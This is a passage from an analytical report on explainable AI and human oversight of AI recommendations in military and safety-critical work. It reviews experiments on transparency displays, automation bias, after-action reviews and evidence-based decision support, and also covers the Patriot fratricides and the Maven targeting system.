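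One squad-robot study found that extra information on the display helped people understand the situation and anticipate what would happen. Others found no improvement in awareness, even when the display gave detailed reasons for the robot's behaviour. The extra information had little effect on how accurately people detected threats, and in one study people given it looked at the display for longer at a time. Participants never had to intervene, so they had no chance to use a better understanding of the robot to make decisions.

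Results were also mixed for people who supervised a system and could take over. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. Operators reported less workload and responded faster to faults when information about the automation appeared next to the component it controlled, or when the system also announced its activities aloud. In a further experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and showed its activities on separate displays. These displays had no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer irregularities and made fewer checks, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from the plant.

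van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency is promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise a system, and that it usually doesn't increase workload. Only two of the studies found an increase. In one of these, participants rated the task as more physically demanding, apparently because they had more text to read. The review records whether each study found an improvement but does not combine the sizes of the effects, and the studies had between ten and 176 participants. Twelve of the 17 used people without relevant expertise. The evidence is therefore better for the direction of the effect on novices than for how much a trained operator would gain.

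### Why these displays seem to work better than explained classifiers

A vehicle display often includes facts the operator cannot learn any other way, such as the state of a drone's battery or the position of a radar. If her decisions improve, it may be because she knows more about the mission, whether or not she understands the AI any better. A saliency map, by contrast, comes from a photograph the analyst can already see, so by the value-of-information test it would be worth nothing to a perfect reasoner.

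An experiment at Purdue University shows how large this difference can be. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched buildings with a robot's help. Before entering each building, they chose light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen. The robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70 per cent of the time.

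The simplest display showed the robot's recommendation and whether it had detected gunmen. Another added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed. The fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers treated the displays as three levels of transparency, but the images gave people new evidence to examine for themselves.

A short calculation shows how much that evidence could matter. If the robot reports no gunmen, there is still a 30 per cent chance that the building contains some, so the average times are:

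light armour: 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds

heavy armour: 7 seconds

Someone with only the robot's report should therefore wear heavy armour in every building, whatever it recommends, so the report alone can't save any time. If the images always revealed whether there were gunmen, she could wear light armour in half the buildings and average five seconds per building, two fewer than with the report alone. The images would then save time overall if they added less than two seconds to each decision. In the experiment, people made the best decisions with the images but took longest to decide. They didn't know how often the robot was wrong, so they couldn't have done this calculation in advance.

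*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two experiments that varied information about the situation separately from work on the plan. In each, 90 people recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. An AI planned a probe's landing, and participants had to approve the plan or abort the mission. They saw six charts of the plan, covering things such as speed and heating. They decided, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

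Two-thirds of the participants first saw the conditions the plan depended on: satellite positions, dust storm locations and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Half of this group also had to answer questions about the conditions. Separately, half of all participants had to rate each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain, which was meant to make them think about the plan.

In the first experiment, the AI was always right. Before seeing its recommendation, people who had seen the conditions gave the same answer as the AI about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for the others. Afterwards, agreement was around 90 per cent in every group, because people who hadn't seen the conditions tended to change their answers to match the AI's. In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time, so this habit led to mistakes. People who had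 seen the conditions were significantly less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, although they still accepted around 40 per cent of them.

This protection took more effort and made the task more mentally demanding. Rating the charts also tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, but did not significantly improve people's decisions with either AI. If operators can take on only limited extra work, a designer would therefore do better to show them the weather than to make them fill in a form about the plan.

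The advantage of seeing the conditions may be smaller in practice. The AI failed only in particular weather, which the other participants couldn't see. People who saw the conditions also learned whether the AI rated those conditions as risky, and this rating was always correct, even in the experiment where its recommendations were sometimes wrong. They therefore had reliable advice as well as context. Srivastava and colleagues also designed the AI's mistakes so that novices could detect them, and set no time limit.

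Better access to facts doesn't explain the Australian results as easily, because the map already showed everyone the hazards and their effects. The Recommender's working added only how it had used that information. It helped because people only had to compare two numbers to check the recommendation, much as a highlighted path let people see whether an AI's route through a maze crossed a wall.

### Understanding and workload

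More information can reduce an operator's workload by saving a search or a calculation, or increase it by adding material to read and interpret. This may be why studies disagree. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites studies that found lower workload with transparency, higher workload or little change. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the lower workload in their experiment to icons and bars, because earlier studies had mostly used text.

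Sanneman and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula, borrowed from information theory. They apply it to explanations of an agent's reward function, the rule that determines how much it values each situation. The aim is to find a simplified description that makes this quantity as large as possible:

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is the full detail of the situation, Y is the situation's value to the agent, and Z is the simplified description. I(Y; Z) measures how much information the description gives about that value, and I(X; Z) measures how much detail the description contains. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The designer chooses β, the penalty for detail, and can raise it for a busier operator.

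Suppose a map has 16 squares, and the drone is equally likely to be in any of them. The squares are grouped into four zones of four, each with a different reward, and the drone's reward depends only on its zone. Naming the exact square takes four bits and naming the zone takes two, but both give two bits of information about the reward. A description's score is the information it gives about the reward minus β times its length in bits. With β at 0.25, squares score 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 and zones score 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so the operator should see the zones.

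In experiments with two simple tasks, people reported more workload when explanations contained more detail by this measure, and understood the agent's rewards less well when simplified explanations distorted them more. However, a measure of understanding based on the agent's behaviour matched the theory in only one task. The other task used more complicated pictures, so counting bits does not guarantee that people can read the display. The formula also accounts for the operator's other duties only if the designer allows for them when choosing β.

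#### Several drones at once

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies an interface that explains the decisions of several small drones as they search for a person. In an early trial with 26 students, 83 per cent couldn't understand or check all the events that occurred at the same time. The researchers then placed a short message beside each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. A longer explanation appeared only if the drone's confidence was low.

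The researchers tested the new design on 78 people recruited online and seven people with drone experience, who watched videos of about 90 seconds. Each online participant saw one of five videos, three of which showed two drones reporting events simultaneously. The researchers compared the two of these three videos in which one of the drones was wrong. With short explanations, 64 per cent of the online participants were aware of both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. Only a few people in each group account for this difference. The short explanations did not reduce reported workload, which had a median of 86.0, compared with 84.5 for the detailed ones.

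People can also know what a drone is doing without noticing that it is wrong. In another video, a single drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Most online participants knew what the drone was doing, but on average they got only 23 per cent of the mission's status right, compared with 62.5 per cent in a video where a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced people also believed the drone had found someone. In the two videos where one of two drones was wrong, only about 20 per cent of the online participants said they had watched both video feeds, which was necessary to check the reports.

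Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't establish this, because every video contained explanations and people might have believed the drones without them. It does show a danger in hiding details when confidence is high. If a drone mistakes a ball for a person with high confidence, the operator will get only a short message, even though she needs to check the evidence.

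#### Using touch as well as sight

Designers can also move some information off the crowded screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone as other vehicles approached it. People had lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone, which could face hazards from above and below. A vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard raised people's awareness ratings without increasing their workload.

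The vest raised these ratings even with the screens switched off. However, participants rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues point out that this type of questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness. A vibration can indicate where a hazard is, but the operator would still need a screen or a voice to learn why the drone has chosen a particular route round it.

### Displays that adapt to the operator

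If an operator's needs change during a mission, the display could change too. Akash and colleagues built a system that decides before each building whether to show the robot's recommendation alone, with the danger bar, or with both the danger bar and the thermal images. They first collected data from 196 people who used each display for a whole mission. They used these data to estimate how the displays affected trust and workload, each of which the model treats as either low or high.

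The system can't observe trust or workload directly, so it infers them from behaviour. Following the recommendation suggests high trust, and a slow answer suggests high workload. After each building, it updates its estimates and chooses the display with the best expected result for this formula:

total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × speed reward

The designer sets ζ, the weight given to good decisions over quick ones, between 0 and 1. At ζ = 0.5, which weights the two equally, the system never showed the thermal images because they slowed operators down too much. At 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the operator was very likely to be trusting the robot too much.

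The researchers tested these settings on another 197 people. Always showing the thermal images still produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between the simplest and fullest displays on both measures, and raising ζ improved decisions but slowed responses. A commander could therefore balance decision quality against speed differently for a raid than for a routine search.

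It is less clear that adapting the display to each person mattered. A system that switched at random between the simplest and fullest displays would probably also produce results between those of the two displays. Akash and colleagues compared their system only with displays that never changed, so they can't separate the benefit of showing the images at the right times from the effect of showing them only some of the time.

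The estimate of trust is also crude. In the model, people with high trust follow the recommendation about 98 per cent of the time, and people with low trust reject it more than 99 per cent of the time, so "trust" means almost the same thing as agreement. If an operator rejects the robot's advice because she can see a gunman in a thermal image, the system will estimate her trust as low, even though she has only relied on better evidence.

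Other signals might give a better estimate of workload. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's workload while she works. However, Sanneman and colleagues warn that sensors for heart rate, skin and eye movements are more intrusive than questionnaires and hard to use outside the laboratory.

Changing the display can itself add to the operator's work. Akash and colleagues estimated their model from missions in which the display stayed the same, so it doesn't account for the effect of switching displays between buildings. An operator who has learned to look for the thermal images may lose time searching for them when the system has left them out as unnecessary.

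## Reviewing, questioning and correcting an AI partner

DARPA wanted users to manage their AI partners effectively as well as understand and trust them. Suppose the operator accepted her drone's detour round the radar, and the drone reached the bridge after the convoy had crossed. She has to work out whether the drone reasoned badly or was unlucky, whether to correct it, and which missions to give it next. She has more time for this than she had during the flight, so she can use longer explanations.

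### After-action review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s to assess the decisions of its own people. A facilitator leads a team through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, and why. The captain in Full Spectrum Command questioned his simulated soldiers in a similar way. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the procedure at Oregon State University for people who assess an AI agent. It has seven steps, which might look like this for the drone:

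1. The facilitator explains the domain, such as how radar and wind affect a flight.
2. The facilitator states the agent's objective: photograph the convoy without being detected.
3. They pause the replay before a decision and go over what should happen next. The operator writes down her prediction.
4. She watches the decision and describes what the drone did.
5. She says why it did so, with the help of the explanation.
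6. She records what she has learned from this decision.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, she records what she has learned from all of them.

The written prediction makes it harder for her to believe afterwards that she would have taken the detour too. Dodge and colleagues included the prediction so that people would question the agent's choice, but they did not test its effect separately.

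Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. The participants watched the team's StarCraft II agent lose a game and looked for faults in its reasoning at two decisions. They all saw the same branching diagram of the agent's predictions, including its estimated chance of winning after each move. The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted two new enemy units from a building that could produce only one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent after one move and 0.1 per cent after an almost identical one.

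The researchers measured recall, the share of the known faults that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's reports that identified a known fault. Suppose a drone's flight record contains ten known faults, and a reviewer files eight reports, four of which identify different known faults. Her recall is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent, and her precision is 4 ÷ 8, or 50 per cent. A reviewer who filed 40 reports and found all ten faults, with one report for each, would have perfect recall but only 25 per cent precision.

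| Average per person | Explanation alone | Explanation and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Recall | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Precision | 11.6% | 17.9% |

People who report more problems usually find more faults but also raise more false alarms. Here recall and precision both improved, although the gain in precision only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues also write that people with the procedure were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. Average recall was about three times as high with the procedure.

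The procedure group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time. They had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another and answer more questions about what they found, and they could label the faults. The experiment tested these differences together, so it can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether prediction helps, because both groups predicted the agent's moves.

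Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and over 80 per cent of their reports did not match any of them. Some of the unmatched reports may have been sensible objections to the agent's strategy, because the researchers had told participants to report anything they considered a problem. But the task was easier than a real review. The researchers had exaggerated some of the subtler faults and cut the diagram down to a part that contained all ten, whereas an operator reviewing a real mission would first have to find the decisions worth examining.

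### Questioning the record

MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a review tool that lets users ask their own questions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool for a person and an AI agent building a house in Minecraft, a setup similar to the laboratory's earlier experiment with the cobot. The tool records video from both partners' viewpoints and from above. It also logs changes in position, materials and activity, along with the active branch of the agent's decision tree. Afterwards, the user can replay the mission and ask GPT-4 questions, which it answers from the log and a description of the agent.

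The answers may be wrong even though the log is right. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which language models explained robots' behaviour from their logs. One had serious problems with accuracy, and the other's explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. A user can check a claim about what the agent did against the video, but to check why it did so, she needs the record of the decision tree, which an agent controlled by a neural network doesn't have.

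### Deciding what to delegate

A review is useful for future missions only if the user can turn it into a rule about when to rely on the AI. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) found that telling people about an AI's general patterns of behaviour can significantly improve the decisions they make with it. This finding supports giving warnings such as "the detector is unreliable in snow", which Guo and colleagues had defended only in principle. A review could supply such a warning if the developers never tested the system in snow.

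People can also learn about an AI partner by working with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested 60 participants on a fast-paced surveillance task. Some had read documentation about the agent, some had trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. The most valuable information was how the agent made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the human. People who trained with the agent worked out much of this. They were also more willing to take risks and try different ways of controlling it, but they reported understanding its internal processes less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured training and free exploration.

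Finding an AI's faults does not guarantee that someone will rely on it appropriately. Other researchers expected that debugging an AI system would improve people's reliance on it, but it did not in their experiment with 234 participants. A reviewer who has found three faults may start rejecting good advice, or assume there are no more to find.

### Correcting the reasons

In explanatory debugging, developed by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, a system shows the user why it made a prediction, the user marks a reason as wrong, and the system changes its model. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted emails into folders. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that EluciDebug showed the user the important words in a message and the size of each folder, both of which influenced the prediction. If the system filed a message under "travel" because it contained the word "flight",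 a user who worked on drones could reduce that word's weight.

This works well with a simple statistical model because each reason corresponds to a number that the software can change. Le and colleagues use a measure called weight of evidence. For the launcher detector, it would be:

weight of a feature = log [P(feature, given a launcher) ÷ P(feature, given another vehicle)]

A positive weight supports "launcher" and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a simple detector has learned these figures from its training photographs:

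| Feature | Share of launchers with it | Share of other vehicles with it | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tube | 80% | 10% | +2.08 |
| Rounded end | 5% | 50% | −2.30 |
| Trees nearby | 60% | 30% | +0.69 |

If a vehicle has all three, the total is +0.47. If launchers and other vehicles are equally common, this gives a 62 per cent probability that the vehicle is a launcher. The analyst knows that the trees are a coincidence in the training photographs, so she sets their weight to zero. The total falls to −0.22 and the probability falls to 44 per cent, which changes the label. Adding the weights assumes that the features occur independently within each type of vehicle, which real features often don't.

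Her correction will also affect every later photograph. If the enemy does hide launchers in woods, it will fix one error and cause others. The online participants who tried to improve the EQUAS team's aircraft detector had a similar problem, because their bad choices cancelled out most of the benefit of their good ones. A unit would therefore have to test each correction on other photographs before adopting it, particularly if several analysts shared the detector.

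The user also needs to see enough of the reasoning to find the mistake. Khanna and colleagues cite two principles from Kulesza's work, that an explanation should be sound (contain nothing false) and complete (leave nothing out). A very complete explanation can make the fault hard to find, but a shorter one may omit the fault or identify it without giving the user enough information to fix it. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who learned only which of a robot's actions had failed were not significantly better at finding a solution than people who had no explanation. People did better when the explanation also described the circumstances. A drone operator who reads "landing failed" knows what went wrong, but "landing failed because a vehicle is on the pad" also suggests what to do.

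Explanatory debugging is much harder with a large neural network, which has no single number for trees. Changing its behaviour usually means retraining it, which can alter its answers to unrelated photographs. An operator normally can't retrain a commercial language model. She can tell it to ignore trees, but that instruction applies only to the current task, and the model may not follow it reliably. The reason the model gave may also not have caused its answer, in which case correcting that reason would leave the cause in place. She may instead have to check every vehicle near woods herself and report the problem to the developer.

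### Taking advice

Some systems let users influence their behaviour without editing the model. The Berkeley team in DARPA's programme developed a driving system that could explain its actions and accept advice in ordinary language. Such a car might explain that it is slowing down because the traffic ahead has stopped, and a passenger might tell it to watch for pedestrians at the next turn. The passenger learns from the explanation what the car has taken into account, so she can mention something it has missed.

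DARPA's managers reported that the ability to give advice raised users' trust beyond what explanations achieved. Users may reasonably trust a car more if they can correct it, but the gain in trust doesn't show that the car drove more safely or that passengers knew when to intervene. To find out, researchers would have to compare the driving with and without advice. They would also have to include bad advice, because a car that obeys every instruction might earn a passenger's trust and still act on her mistakes.

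### Evidence for and against each answer

The methods so far begin with something the AI has decided or done. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that decision-support systems should often not recommend an answer. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 audience members preferred Bluster. This is weak support for his proposal, since people often prefer explanations that don't help them.

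Miller's main argument is that a recommendation interrupts the way people make decisions. Experts tend to think of a likely answer quickly and then look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, the best performers reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. A recommendation directs attention to the machine's answer instead, and the explanation then supplies reasons to accept it. Cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation, so in Miller's terms it is still Bluster.

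In a focus group reported in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), people who investigate failed tests described a related problem with reports written by language models. They warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. Similarly, an analyst who has read that a vehicle is a launcher may keep looking for a launcher even after she has rejected the explanation.

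Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights the three most likely of seven conditions and lets the doctor choose which to examine. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's colour and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. The launcher detector could similarly show how the tube and the rounded end count for or against both "launcher" and "tanker". A contrast such as "launcher, not tanker, because of the tube" would give only the evidence for the detector's answer.

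#### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea with 302 people recruited online. Each participant classed 12 houses as low, medium or high in price, and the AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's answer with the weights of evidence for it. A second saw the same weights without the answer. The third saw the weights of evidence for all three price levels, also without the answer.

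| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence for every price had significantly better Brier scores than either other group. They chose the AI's wrong answers much less often than people who saw its recommendation, but also missed more of its right ones. The Brier score combines accuracy with confidence, so some of the improvement may have come from people being less sure of their wrong answers.

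Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the first group, people who saw all the evidence agreed with the AI 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong and 6.6 points less often when it was right. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, and everyone who stopped following a wrong answer then chose the correct one, the change in correct decisions per 100 would be:

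20.6 × (1 − *p*) − 6.6 × *p*

Withholding the AI's recommendation reduces mistakes only if the AI is right less than about 76 per cent of the time. If a detector were right 90 per cent of the time and analysts agreed with it at the same rates, they would make about four more mistakes per 100 vehicles without its recommendation than with it. The calculation favours Miller's approach because it ignores the fact that some people who reject a wrong answer will choose another wrong one. However, people might agree with a more accurate AI at different rates.

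Evaluative AI removes the recommendation, but users still depend on what the model has learned, so the evidence it presents can mislead them. When participants estimated one house's price, all the weights supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. They all chose medium, but the actual price was high.

The experiment found no measurable increase in decision time, although it used only three possible answers and did not measure mental effort. Miller doubts that his approach will reduce the effort of deciding, and recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. It could suit an analyst assessing one disputed launcher, but probably not an operator with 40 seconds to approve a route. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer without evidence, so it can't show whether Miller's design works better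 than giving the answer alone. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to photographs, with a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

### DARPA's work on dialogue

DARPA's later programme, *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT), also addresses overreliance, this time in conversations with AI systems. DARPA is concerned that companies design chatbots to be easy to use, which may lead people to accept their output uncritically. It wants software that tracks what both the user and the AI assume, assesses the consequences of possible actions, and slows the conversation down when the stakes are high. The software might show the user the question "Have you explored other options?" or list its own assumptions for the user to check. In the drone example, one such assumption would be that the radar on the hill still works.

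The projects have produced designs, language-model methods and some experiments with users. BECAREFUL, which involves Northeastern University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Southern California, studies "positive friction". *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for pauses, questions and statements of assumptions that make people think, and classifies its types. The project also developed a way for a dialogue system to ask for confirmation when it is uncertain or may have made an error. FACT also helped fund *Adjust for Trust*, which proposes varying explanations according to the user's trust.

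*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) describes a language model that intervenes when collaborators hold contradictory beliefs that may block their progress. If one analyst thinks the vehicle is a launcher and another has seen evidence that it isn't, the model would prompt them to re-examine the evidence before either gives way. FACT supported related work on training such agents, including the *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025).

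In a FACT project involving the University of Maryland, an AI suggested moves and messages to people playing a dozen games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. The project reported that some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced players. Having advice available could help even if players didn't follow it, perhaps because it made them reconsider their plans.

Another of the project's papers comes closer to testing Miller's idea. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or search results. People using the explanations were much faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving arguments both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but did not work better than showing people the text the system had retrieved. For an analyst working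 from written reports, an interface that opens the relevant passage may therefore be as useful as one that argues both sides.

It is also unclear how many questions an AI should ask. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026), which judges collaborations by their quality and cost, found that 44 per cent of the AI's turns in productive sessions included probing questions, compared with 27 per cent in unproductive ones. But the AI asked an average of 1.81 questions per session in both. The share was higher in productive sessions because they were about half as long. They may have been shorter because early questions prevented later confusion, or because the tasks were easier and needed less conversation. To find out which, researchers would have to vary when the AI asks its questions while keeping the task the same.

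## Explanation in fielded military systems

Most people in the experiments risked losing only a small bonus if they rejected an AI's answer. A targeting analyst in wartime may be ten hours into her shift, with a list to finish before the aircraft take off and a superior who ordered the unit to use the system. Researchers have tested the effects of time pressure, at least on simple tasks, but they know much less about the effects of fatigue and rank.

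The cost-benefit account of overreliance suggests that explanations should still help when they let the analyst check a recommendation at a glance, but probably won't when she has to study them. Checking takes more effort when she is tired, the time it takes matters more when she has a deadline, and she may have to justify the delay to her commander if she slows the unit down. The prediction comes from laboratory results, but an older weapon system shows how training and doctrine can also discourage people from checking.

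### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought it was attacking them. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

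The British board of inquiry into the first incident found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on identifying false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

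The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and ran the system in a largely automatic mode. That mode made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the system recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms:

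share of missile warnings that are false = 4 ÷ (4 + 9) = 31 per cent

An operator who knew only that the system was right about 99.99 per cent of aircraft would not have known that nearly a third of its missile warnings were false.

Explaining why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile might not have saved the aircraft. The British board found that Patriot's criteria for these missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered many types from around the world. A display listing the criteria the Tornado had met would have explained the classification accurately, but it would have helped the Patriot crew only if they knew that friendly aircraft could also meet those criteria. With a minute to decide, the crew would have benefited more from a short warning that friendly aircraft were returning along that route.

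### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested deference on a similar problem with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's, and some then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst before they could change their answer. The study also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

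People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the AI was described also affected whether people changed their answers.

A short introductory course could therefore turn reluctant users into overreliant ones. The experiment can't establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and taught them nothing. The participants were also members of the public with no commander and no lives at stake, and the AI gave no reasons for its suggestions.

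Armed forces that want their personnel to use AI talk more about building trust than about preventing deference. According to Tucker (2026), *Will airmen trust AI?*, the Air Force's plans depend on leaders and operators becoming comfortable with AI agents, which will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026), *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports on a conference panel about drone defence, a task that may give an officer only seconds to respond. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, told the panel that officers who know that a directed-energy weapon works and will save their scarce interceptors will "be able to push that button". He expects people to take part in each decision at first, but eventually only to start the process.

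In Hiatt's example, the officer's confidence comes from knowing how the weapon performs, and an explanation of each shot would probably arrive too late to use. Defense News reported in July 2026 that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, similarly expects simulations and exercises to be the key to trust between operators and the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Patriot inquiries suggest that such exercises need to include false alarms, because crews will practise agreeing with the simulated system if it is nearly always right.

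### What the rules require

Military rules on explanation serve operators, who need to understand a system well enough to make a decision now, and investigators, who need records to reconstruct that decision months later. The main American, NATO and British texts differ in how much weight they give each need.

| Text | Operative words | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (revised 2023) | The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give feedback on the system's status | Operators |
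| The Pentagon's "traceable" principle (2020) | "Relevant personnel" must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies" | Developers, commanders and auditors |
| NATO's principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review procedures | Users and reviewers, without naming either |
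| Britain's JSP 936 on dependable AI (2024) | Systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Whoever counts as relevant |

Only the American directive mentions the operator. The others leave officials to decide how much understanding is appropriate, and none of these passages requires an interface to give the reasons for each recommendation. The British principle comes closest because it covers outputs as well as systems, and designers are expected to build in ways to understand them.

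The directive applies to weapon systems and requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters doesn't fire weapons, so the directive's rules for interfaces probably don't apply to it directly, even if officers use it to approve hundreds of strikes.

A system can give an auditor enough information but give the operator too little. Suppose a targeting program logs the source and date of every database entry but shows only a coloured box on the screen. An investigator could later find that an entry was ten years old, but the officer who approved the strike would not have known. Conversely, if a language model writes a reason on request and nobody saves it, an investigator who asks again can't assume she is reading what the officer read, because the model may word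 the reason differently.

In 2026, Pentagon policy shifted towards faster adoption of AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a January strategy that requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it made no office responsible for checking this and directed no money to the work. These changes do not address what an interface must show, but the 30-day deadline leaves little time to find out how operators respond to a new model's explanations.

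### The Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the most prominent American example of AI in targeting. It began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone video and now combines more than 150 sources of data. Users identify targets, weigh their options and track the results in a single interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Users no longer have to switch between programs, but they may also lose a chance to notice when two programs give conflicting information.

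Use of Maven has spread quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). If Horowitz and Kahn's results carry over to soldiers, many of these new users may know just enough about AI to defer to it.

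The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Kane and Chaudhry give a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Accounts describe Maven's role differently. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the headquarters in charge, used it to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* cites defence officials who said Maven was used to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. These figures don't separate new targets that Maven found from existing ones it only ranked, and users have less to check when a program only ranks an existing list.

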